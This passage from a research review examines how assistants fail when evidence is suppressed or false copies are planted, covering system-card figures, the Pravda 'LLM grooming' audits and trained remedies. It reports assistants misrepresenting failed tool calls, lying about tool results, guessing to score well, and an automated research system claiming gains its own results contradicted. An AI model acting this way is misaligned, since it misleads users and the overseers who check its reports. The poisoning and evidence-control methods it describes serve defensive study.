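A model that reflects without an external check has only the information it had before, and one could argue that this makes unaided self-correction pointless. The proof about identical search results in the theory section applies here too. If the model's weights and context would be the same whether Ostrivane is dangerous or harmless, the model cannot work out which is true, no matter how long it reflects.

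Reflection can still help, because a model's first answer may not have used all the information available to it. Liu and colleagues found a small gain of this kind on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it first answered without reasoning. Revising with reasons raised the score to 75.92%, the same as when it reasoned from the start, so the gain apparently came from reasoning that the first attempt had left out.

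The open-answer questions in BBEH provide stronger evidence. A model can fix a multiple-choice answer by luck because it has only a few options to try, but luck is a less likely explanation when it must produce the answer itself. On the open-answer questions, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 22% of its wrong answers and changed only 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. It already had the ability to answer the questions it corrected but had not used it the first time.

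This is weaker evidence about recalling facts, because BBEH mainly tests reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested factual recall with closed-book HotpotQA questions. After two rounds of revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy went from 26% to 25% and GPT-4's from 49% to 43%. With only 100 questions, these drops are too small to establish that revision does harm, but they give no sign that rereading an answer brings back a forgotten fact. In the experiments on models' own knowledge, adding a date to a question did bring out newer facts. A specific cue may therefore work better than a general request to check, though the questions and models were too different for a direct comparison.

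Without an external check, a model can thus revise its answer only as far as its weights and context support. If neither contains the Ostrivane warning, the best it can do is abstain. The main scores in these experiments count only right answers, so they don't show how often reviewing an answer makes the model usefully cautious.

### When someone else controls the check

A check improves answers by determining which ones are kept, so whoever controls it can determine which errors remain. Cai and colleagues make this point statistically. They treat a check's result as evidence that changes how probable an answer seems, and if the model misjudges how reliable the check is, that evidence can move it away from the truth. None of the experiments in this section tests a check under hostile control, but their results indicate what would probably happen.

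In the design where GPT-4 kept answering until a program accepted one of its colorings, a person who controlled the check could turn an occasional mistake into the usual result. If a model gave a certain false answer in 10% of its attempts, the attempts were independent, and the check accepted only that answer, the model would end with it in 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, of cases after up to 15 attempts, and the user would see an answer that had passed a check.

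Real attempts are less independent than this. If they were independent, GPT-4's 16% success rate on graph coloring would have risen to 93% over 15 attempts with the honest program. The measured rate was 40%, presumably because GPT-4 failed on some graphs every time. A dishonest check would have the same limit, since it cannot select a false answer that the model never proposes.

A check can do damage just by rejecting correct answers, as happened when GPT-4 checked colorings itself. A blocked search apparently had the same effect on the agents that dropped correct answers when they found no supporting page, so withholding documents can be a way to control a check.

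Someone can also apply selective showing to a check by removing parts of it. If a test suite leaves out the one case in which a program fails, every test passes and every reported result is true, so the model has no failure to learn from. An interpreter that reports results accurately doesn't help, because it runs only the tests it receives.

Mathematics and code offer some protection because other people can repeat the check. If someone tampers with a proof checker, anyone with the proof can run it through another copy of the checker, and a user who distrusts a test suite can write another test. A model can check a SAT solution by substitution without relying on anyone else, provided its context contains the right formula. Repeating a search for the Ostrivane warning protects the user only if the second search can reach a record that the first operator doesn't control.

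## What has been observed in deployed assistants

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew which documents contained the correction and decided whether a model could find them. Nobody has that control over the open web. An observer can record an assistant's answers but usually can't tell which pages it missed or what it would have answered after reading them. Developers have somewhat more control because they can switch off an assistant's search tool and ask the same questions again.

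### The same questions with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's tests of the model, compares the share of false claims in answers written with and without browsing. The questions came from the public sets LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about particular people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them with its own browsing tool. The results appear in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The table shows the results for o3 and for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering.

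| Questions | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, people and places | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing lowered the error rate by about three quarters on biographies, but only by a quarter to a third on broad concepts. A biography consists largely of dates, places and jobs, and a model may have seen few documents about any one person, so it probably gains more from looking these facts up.

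Still, the choice of model mattered more than browsing. On all three kinds of question, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 did with it. For facts old enough to be in the training data, a model that remembers more, or makes fewer claims it is unsure of, can do without much of the help from search.

Switching off browsing removes every page, including the misleading ones, as well as the unsuccessful searches that can make a model doubt a right answer. Comparing results with and without browsing therefore shows how much search helps on balance, which may be very different from the harm done by removing one correction and leaving everything else.

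The scoring also misses some errors that matter here. An answer about Ostrivane that accurately listed the tablet's benefits but left out the liver warning would contain no false claims, so its error rate would be zero. Because o3 checked the claims by browsing, it could not have found a correction that wasn't on the web.

The low error rates depend on the type of question too. In a long answer, a model can keep to claims it is sure of. SimpleQA, another public test, asks for one short fact at a time. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of its questions correctly and 40% wrongly, so it abstained on at most about 5%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, was right about as often (24%) but wrong on 75%. The newer model apparently had no more knowledge than the older one, but it abstained on about half of the questions instead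 of guessing.

In a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress, an outside researcher named Asai reports that GPT-5 got 39% of its scientific citations wrong when it had no internet access.

OpenAI also measured errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. According to its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3. The 4.5% figure is several times gpt-5-thinking's error rate on the public tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 with browsing on in each of five subject areas, including current events and news.

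A language model graded these answers as well. OpenAI had people check the grader it used for GPT-5, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI found that the grader was right in most of the disagreements, but that much disagreement makes the differences between models more trustworthy than an individual figure such as 1%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. The card doesn't separate its factuality results by whether the model could browse. Errors caused by missing evidence are also probably underrepresented in this test, because users can flag only the errors they notice. A woman who reads a convincing answer about Ostrivane and never hears of the warning has no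 reason to flag it.

### What an assistant reports when its search tool is broken

OpenAI also tests whether a model admits that it couldn't look something up. In one test, the questions require browsing, but every call to the browsing tool returns an error. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did. The share of deceptive responses was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. In the later card, it was 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2.

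Training on the same kind of failure probably explains much of the large drop after o3. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks whose tools were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. Progress seems to have continued since. In a similar test, Astra failed to acknowledge the missing search tool about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests measure whether a model is honest about its search, not whether its answer is right. A model can do well by answering from memory and mentioning that its search failed. That would still help the user asking about Ostrivane, because she would know to check elsewhere. But the tests always give the model an error message, and searching an index without the warning would not produce one.

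The user's instructions can also discourage a model from admitting that its evidence is missing. OpenAI asked questions about scientific charts after removing the images. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and 54% of the time when the requirements were more lenient. GPT-5.1, the older model, attempted an answer about 34% of the time in both cases. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's failure to its prioritizing the output format over abstaining. A developer who asks for short answers could therefore prevent the model from saying that it lacks the evidence.

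OpenAI also ran monitors over large samples of real-use traffic from tests before GPT-5.2's release. The monitors classified the model as deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The categories included lying about what a tool had returned and inventing facts or citations. The monitors looked for mismatches between the model's reasoning and its answer, so an assistant that had never seen the liver warning could sincerely call Ostrivane safe without triggering them.

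### Denying the date and denying the news

Some of the clearest public failures involve facts newer than the model's training data. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model kept responding that the year was still 2024, the last year its training data covered. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and it responded with accusations that he was trying to trick it.

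Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it and accepted the date.

The correcting evidence was already in the context, but all of it had come from the user, and a user can forge a screenshot. The search tool provided a check that Karpathy did not control. Without it, some doubt about the articles was reasonable. Being sure that the year was 2024 was less reasonable, because people always use a model after its training has ended, so a later date should not be surprising. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often the same evidence would fail to persuade the model.

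On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that *Wired* used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked Perplexity, a search service built on language models.

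ChatGPT denied the capture, replying, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media might have caused confusion. Perplexity also denied it and told the user that any such claims were probably misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake. Reports of the capture must therefore have been available online by then, so a lack of published evidence can't explain the two denials.

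*Wired* said such errors were to be expected because the models' training data ended before the event. The training data for the version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January, they put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that ChatGPT had been inconsistent about when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

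That is the most plausible explanation, but the two tests differ in more than whether ChatGPT searched. Far more coverage was available by 5 January, and OpenAI may have adjusted ChatGPT after the bad publicity. Asking the question twice at the same hour, once with search forced on, would have isolated the effect of searching.

A Perplexity spokesperson gave *Wired* a different reason for the service's error, saying it had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center's researchers take this to mean that Perplexity used less computing power on the question, which could have led to an answer based on old data. If so, an automatic decision that the user couldn't see kept the evidence from the model.

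The wording of the denials may have done further harm, because an assistant that calls true news misinformation gives the user a reason to distrust reports that would correct the assistant. Training models to challenge false premises has the same drawback. Chen and colleagues' tests of such corrections included no true premises, so a model that rejected anything surprising could have done well on them, even though it would also have rejected the news about Maduro.

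These cases show that deployed assistants sometimes deny true, easily found facts, and that the same products answered correctly once they searched. They can't show how common the problem is, because people are more likely to publicize absurd answers than correct ones.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

Audits give a better idea of how often assistants repeat false claims, because the auditors choose their questions in advance and count every answer. The results still depend heavily on the questions. Two audits in 2025 looked for the influence of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper. One found that assistants repeated false claims in 33% of responses, the other in 5%.

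The higher figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, describe a Moscow-based network's strategy of filling search results and web crawlers with falsehoods so that chatbots will repeat them. They report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Others call this strategy "LLM grooming". It would be a form of poisoning, and perhaps also of crowding out.

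In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) propose instead that an assistant may cite a Pravda site because it found nothing better. This can happen in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists.

The two teams worked quite differently. The details of NewsGuard's method below come from United24 Media.

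| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Assistants | 10, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok |
| Subjects | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 5 of NewsGuard's claims, 3 widely debunked claims and 5 narrow ones modeled on Pravda stories |
| Wording | "Innocent", "leading" and "malign" versions of each | One neutral yes-or-no question for each |
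| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33% | 5% |

Prompt wording probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard's leading and malign prompts, as their names suggest, put more pressure on the assistant. NewsGuard's single rate combines all three of its prompt styles, so it doesn't show how often someone who only wants information would get a false answer. It is more relevant to a user who already believes the story or wants help spreading it.

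The teams may also have counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted some responses that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. They also say NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying responses, which makes their criticism hard to check. According to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, 18.22% of the responses NewsGuard collected gave no answer, so roughly 48% must have refuted the claim.

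Timing is another possible cause, because NewsGuard's findings had been public for nearly seven weeks when Alyukov and colleagues ran their test. By then, search tools could have found articles debunking claims that few people had previously written about, and developers could have changed their products. An informal test in November 2025 fits this explanation. When a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's claims on ChatGPT and Copilot, both assistants called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. But one was the claim about Truth Social, and that question had produced no links to Pravda sites even in April, according to the appendix by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

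### Whether gaps in coverage explain the false answers

Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which questions led assistants to cite Pravda sites. Of the 416 responses, 34 cited one. Assistants cited Pravda sites in 12.5% of responses to the narrow questions modeled on Pravda stories (20 responses), such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia, and in about 9% of responses to NewsGuard's questions (14 responses). None of the 96 responses to the widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

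This pattern is good evidence that reliable coverage protects an assistant. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, which should also produce more Pravda citations on obscure topics, because false articles have less competition there. In the crowding-out experiments, too, the false passages did the most damage when few other pages could reach the model. Alyukov and colleagues argue instead that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions.

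The citations were also concentrated in one product. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, and Grok did so in 6 of its 104 responses. The other 28 citations came from Copilot, in about 27% of its responses. All four assistants answered the same questions, so a gap in coverage can't be the whole cause. The search engine behind each product, or its rules about which sources to use, must matter too.

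The responses that cited Pravda sites were mostly not the ones that supported false claims. Only 4 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, which made up 13.5% of its responses, and never cited the network. Pravda citations therefore explain few of the false answers, and the others could have come from different websites, the model's weights or invention.

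Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out invention, but they think it unlikely because several assistants supported the same claims and none made up web addresses. Gemini's false answers do look somewhat unstable, though. Its answers to the same question differed on the false claim in 17% of cases on average, compared with 3–4% for the other assistants. A model reading the same false article each time would probably have been more consistent.

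Most responses that cited the Pravda network did not endorse its claims. Of the 30 that cited a Pravda site without supporting a false claim, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, which could make a propaganda site look like an ordinary news source.

The user's location also affected what the assistants found. The researchers asked every question in English from both Manchester and Bern. Responses in Manchester were less likely to cite Russian state-controlled sources than those in Bern, but there was no clear difference for Pravda sites or false claims. Two people asking the same question can therefore get answers based on different evidence without knowing it.

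### What the audits can establish about intent

Most of the evidence that the network is aimed at chatbots comes from outside the audits. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI." His remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that the people running the Pravda sites were acting on it.

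The network's small audience is another clue that it may be aimed at chatbots. The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than individual people. But the audience would also be small if the network had tried and failed to attract human readers. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" are more cautious about motive than NewsGuard, and in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* they write only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda.

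Alyukov and colleagues think the network is probably not targeting data voids, because its sites mostly translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Someone trying to exploit gaps in coverage would presumably concentrate on obscure topics. This is a fair objection to precise targeting, but a publisher who wanted to influence AI systems could also publish on every topic, including some that others haven't covered.

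Seeding and data voids can also work together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that return Russian state media, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. A planted false page is most likely to succeed when no correction is available. An audit that records only questions and answers can't determine how much the planting and the lack of a correction each contributed.

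Neither audit could observe the models' training data. If a model had learned a false claim from Pravda articles during training, it might repeat the claim without citing them, and Alyukov and colleagues would have recorded a false answer with no Pravda link. Testing the same models closed-book would help show whether the claim was in their weights, though not which website it came from.

To find out whether missing evidence caused an assistant's false answers, researchers would need to supply that evidence. They could publish accurate pages on a randomly chosen half of a set of obscure claims, and ask the assistant about every claim before and after search engines indexed the pages. If false answers became less common only for the claims with new pages, the missing evidence must have been part of the cause, regardless of what the people spreading the claims intended.

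An assistant's search may find no correction even if nobody has suppressed one. There may be no correction to find, or a reliable newspaper may have published one but blocked the assistant's search crawler, perhaps to protect its subscriptions. The operators of a propaganda site have every reason to let the crawler in. Counting the sites that block crawlers could show how much reporting an assistant can't reach directly, but not how many answers change as a result.

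## Trials of remedies

A remedy for suppressed evidence can bring the missing evidence back into the context. It can also make the gap visible, so that the model abstains or the user looks elsewhere. Other remedies only filter the passages that have already arrived. In the theory section's formula, bringing evidence back raises r, and making the gap visible lowers δ0, the rate of false answers when the context contains no refutation. If one party controls every source the model can reach, only lowering δ0 can protect the user.

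### Why exact-match training teaches guessing

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, which makes the behavior behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A common score is exact match, which gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. An agent with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so training favors guessing even when the evidence is weak.

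Yang and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B with the method used to train Search-R1. Before this training, the model abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, abstention fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs, although the prompt still allowed the model to abstain.

The obvious remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns +1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

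p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and the agent should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%. With λ = 9, the threshold is 90%, which might suit a question about a medicine. Exact match corresponds to λ = 0, so the agent should answer if it has any chance of being right.

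Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.10, which sets the threshold at only 9%. They rewarded a right answer with 0.25 if the agent had not retrieved the passage that states it, which raises the threshold in that case to 0.10/0.35, or 29%. On questions whose evidence had been deleted, they gave a reward of +1 for abstaining.

A penalty can also go wrong because of how the training program scales scores. A standard method compares several attempts at the same question and divides their scores by their spread. If every attempt was either wrong or an abstention, the division cancels λ, so a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. Yang and colleagues dropped the division after training this way with λ = 0.10 raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps.

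The rule also depends on the agent's own estimate of p, which suppression can distort. Penalizing errors doesn't teach the agent that someone else chose its evidence. In the ten-test example from the theory section, the trusting reader was 93% confident in the claim and the informed reader 62%. With λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the trusting reader would answer and the informed reader would abstain.

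### Training an agent to search past the copies

Yang and colleagues' method, EchoSpec, has two training stages. In the first, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, worked through practice questions with a note naming the articles that led to each answer. The researchers kept a run only if the model retrieved the evidence and answered correctly or, when they had deleted the evidence, abstained after at least three searches. The model also had to see the name of each new article in a passage before searching for it, so it could not just follow the note. The researchers then removed the note from the 3,582 runs that passed and trained the smaller model to imitate them.

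The second stage was reinforcement learning with the penalty described above, plus a bonus for retrieving the evidence or the articles leading to it. The bonus was the same whether the agent answered or abstained, so it encouraged searching without changing the threshold. The practice collections contained echoes of both true and false claims, worded the same way, which kept the agent from learning to judge a claim by its style.

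Search-R1 had got the question about William Flannery's employer wrong. The trained agent saw echoes on this question too, but it also retrieved the article on Flannery, searched for Hearst, and found the correct year on its third search.

The table gives results across all 1,114 test questions, except that deference covers only those the agent answered correctly on the clean collection.

| Model and training | Deference, 8 echoes | Evidence reach, 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes | Abstained, evidence deleted |
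|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added training | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, penalty reward without the first stage | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first stage only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both stages | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 70.0% | 10.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
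| Llama-3.1-8B, both stages | 30.6% | 26.5% | 17.2% | 52.5% |

With both stages, deference to eight echoes fell to 29–31%, and reach rose to 26–27%. Most of the gain in reach held with two retrievers not used in training. But nearly three quarters of the runs still missed the buried evidence, and the agents answered only about 17% of the questions correctly. Letting the trained Qwen model read five passages per search instead of three raised its reach to 35%, while allowing it eight searches instead of four raised it only to 28%.

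The agent seems to have learned different things from the two stages. The penalty alone hardly improved reach, so the agent probably learned to keep searching mainly by imitation. When Yang and colleagues kept both stages but removed the penalty, deference and reach stayed about the same, but abstention on deleted-evidence questions fell to 20.6%.

The abstention results are mixed. The trained Qwen model abstained far more than one trained with exact match, but less than it had before any training. It also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, and deleting the evidence raised that rate by only about 10 percentage points. Llama did better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions with deleted evidence and 25.0% with intact evidence. *AWA-RL*, an earlier agent that other researchers trained with an abstention reward, almost never abstained on deleted-evidence questions. On one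 set, 60% of its runs reached the limit with yet another search request.

An average also obscures how much the results depend on which model wrote the echoes. The trained Qwen model deferred on 19.0% of questions when the test echoes came from the model that wrote the training echoes, but on 38.8% when they came from a different model. An outsider's text would probably be closer to the second case. In runs where the trained model retrieved the evidence, it deferred only 6% of the time with the familiar echoes and 13% with the unfamiliar ones. In runs where it missed the evidence, those rates were 32% and 57%.

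The training has drawbacks. With eight echoes in the collection, the trained Qwen model made 2.8 searches per question, compared with 1.9 for Search-R1. On seven ordinary question sets, the trained model abstained about a quarter of the time, and Search-R1 correctly answered 22% of the questions it abstained on. But 47% of the answers the trained model gave were right, compared with 38% of Search-R1's.

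Better searching doesn't help if one party controls every source. The agent can still abstain, but such a party could both delete evidence and add false echoes, and none of the ten test conditions combined the two. EchoSpec also trains the agent to accept a changed primary source. When Yang and colleagues edited the passage that states the answer, the trained Qwen model gave the edited answer on 14–17% of questions, up from 8–10%. This behavior is right only if the regulator itself revised the notice.

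### Telling a model to abstain

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026) tested a combination close to the one absent from EchoSpec. The researcher gave three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the missing condition, all five passages were on related subjects but lacked the answer. In the misleading condition, one was a genuine passage in which the researcher had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Abstaining was correct in both conditions, and each response had to state whether the model was answering or abstaining.

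The study compared a basic prompt, two prompts about abstaining, and two automatic checks. The table averages results over the three models and questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Its last column covers questions that a model answered correctly when given good evidence and the simple abstention instruction.

| Instruction or check | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, good evidence | Abstained though able to answer |
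|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | Under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the model's memory disagrees | Under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | Under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

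With the simple instruction, the models almost always abstained when the evidence was missing, but when one misleading passage was present they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. The instruction is to judge whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and a forged passage does contain enough. True but selected reports on Ostrivane would probably cause the same problem, because they also make the context look sufficient.

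The near-perfect abstention with missing evidence is surprising because Qwen2.5-7B abstained on only about half of the deleted-evidence questions in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The questions and prompts differed, but requiring the model to make an explicit decision may have helped, as it seemed to help the agents that had to allow, block or defer an action. A developer can add that requirement without training the model, though it only makes missing evidence more visible and doesn't retrieve it.

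The simple instruction also removed 378 answers that the models had given with good evidence, and 46% of those were right. The two checks, which each compare the passages with the model's closed-book answer, lost many more right answers. The first removed half of the right answers that the models could give.

These checks could make the Ostrivane case worse. The model's memory and the selected reports both indicate that the tablet is safe, so neither check would flag the reports. The study found this weakness in the second check, which failed when the model's memory and the misleading passage gave the same wrong answer. If the genuine warning got through, it would contradict the model's memory, and the model would abstain.

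The notices of failed searches and the *DRNOISE* prompts that warned about summaries also reduced false answers, but in both cases the experimenters knew in advance what was wrong.

### Merging copies and tracing them to a source

Another approach changes how a system counts its sources, without changing the model. Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 paper, *Evidence Laundering*, in which Zhou and colleagues found that research agents treat paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. Their remedy, a provenance gate, reduced this effect by merging pages whose writing shares the same underlying structure, so that many copies count as one.

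The gate detects that pages share an author only if they look alike, so it misses copies that have no common template. Yang and colleagues tested the gate on their own echoes, which a language model had paraphrased without a common template. With eight false echoes, Qwen2.5-7B deferred on 59.4% of questions with the gate and 58.8% without it.

*TrustRAG*, a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious clusters, did much better against the same echoes. It lowered deference to 22.8%, but reach rose only from 7.1% to 11.4%. In the Flannery case, it removed the echoes, and the model then abstained without looking for Hearst. The filter also didn't distinguish true repetition from false. When the eight echoes gave the right answer, it cut the model's accuracy from 43–52% to 21–25%.

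A filter can bring evidence back if the search tool replaces the removed pages with lower-ranked ones. When Yang and colleagues combined EchoSpec with a filter that removed near-duplicates before the tool selected its top three passages, reach rose from 25.8% to 36.2%, but deference hardly changed. Combining EchoSpec with TrustRAG gave lower reach (29.4%) and much lower deference (12.8%). For long research reports, Zhu and colleagues tried defenses before and after the research stage, separately and together. These reduced the adoption of false conclusions but did not eliminate it.

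Similar wording only suggests a common origin, so some researchers propose recording the origin directly. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) treats two records as independent only if each has an acceptable original source and the two share none. A newspaper report and a blog post based on the same press release would count once. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies the same idea in a prompt that tells a grading model to trace each citation to its origin and find at least two separate origins.

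Such a record can be false or incomplete. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that people who want to appear independent can hide or falsify where their material came from, and that honest records can still miss a common source. Sources with separate origins can also be one-sided. Three hospitals could each publish accurate one-month liver tests on Ostrivane, and someone could choose those three reports because the tests were too short to find the damage. Counting sources correctly would make the model give less weight to repetition, but it would not reveal the missing warning.

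### A proposal to link every claim to its support

In February 2026, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues proposed in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that research agents record the support for every claim in a report. The record would be a graph connecting sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link would have a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links would also have a strength between 0 and 1. A reader could follow the links from a sentence in the report back to the passages behind it.

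They propose four measurements:

- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source actually supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Cited pages do not always support the claims attached to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Rasheed and colleagues describe a paper in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, claimed improved training efficiency although its own results showed higher computing costs. Outside evaluators spent hours going through the code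 and logs to work out what had happened. The system already had the evidence needed to correct the claim, and a link from the claim to the cost figures could have exposed the conflict.

Rasheed and colleagues propose this remedy but report no test of whether such graphs make agents more accurate or experts faster. They answer the objection that continuous checking would be slow and expensive by arguing that it costs less than finding mistakes later. This is plausible, but it depends on how often a report contains a serious error.

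Such an audit could catch some selective showing. If a report concludes from one-month tests that six months of Ostrivane is safe, the soundness check should flag the claim as unsupported. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. In the *Charlie Hebdo* example, such a record could have shown that the idea that the officer died first came from the analyst, not the posts.

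But a report can pass every check and still omit the warning. Contradiction transparency is defined as

conflicts disclosed / conflicts among the retrieved sources

Neither number reflects a warning that the agent never retrieved. If the report states only that liver tests were normal after one month, every claim has a source, every source supports its claim, and there is no conflict to disclose. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes a system with a related check. It gathers the material from a debate between agents into a fixed collection and blocks any final report that the collection doesn't sufficiently support. This can expose an invented claim, but it has the same limit because it adds no evidence.

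Recording the search as well as the report would help a little. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) observes that a report can summarize its sources faithfully even when the agent chose a one-sided set, and that the report alone can't show whether the set was one-sided because of what the search returned, which documents the agent opened or when it stopped searching. The researchers therefore compare what the agent read with a larger pool of candidate documents. This can reveal that the agent passed over a warning in the results, but not that someone deleted the warning before the pool was formed.

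### What an independent second channel would add

When one party controls every source, these remedies can at best make the model abstain or state its conclusion more narrowly. Recovering the warning requires a channel that the party doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the medicines regulator's database. The abstention study leaves a second, independent retrieval to future work, so the benefit of such a channel is mostly argued rather than tested.

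A second channel helps more if it doesn't tend to fail in the same cases as the first. With eight echoes, the trained Qwen model reached the evidence in about 26% of runs. If a second channel reached it equally often and failed independently of the first, at least one of them would reach it in about 45% of runs (1 − 0.74²). Real channels would probably add less, because evidence that is hard to find in one place is often hard to find elsewhere.

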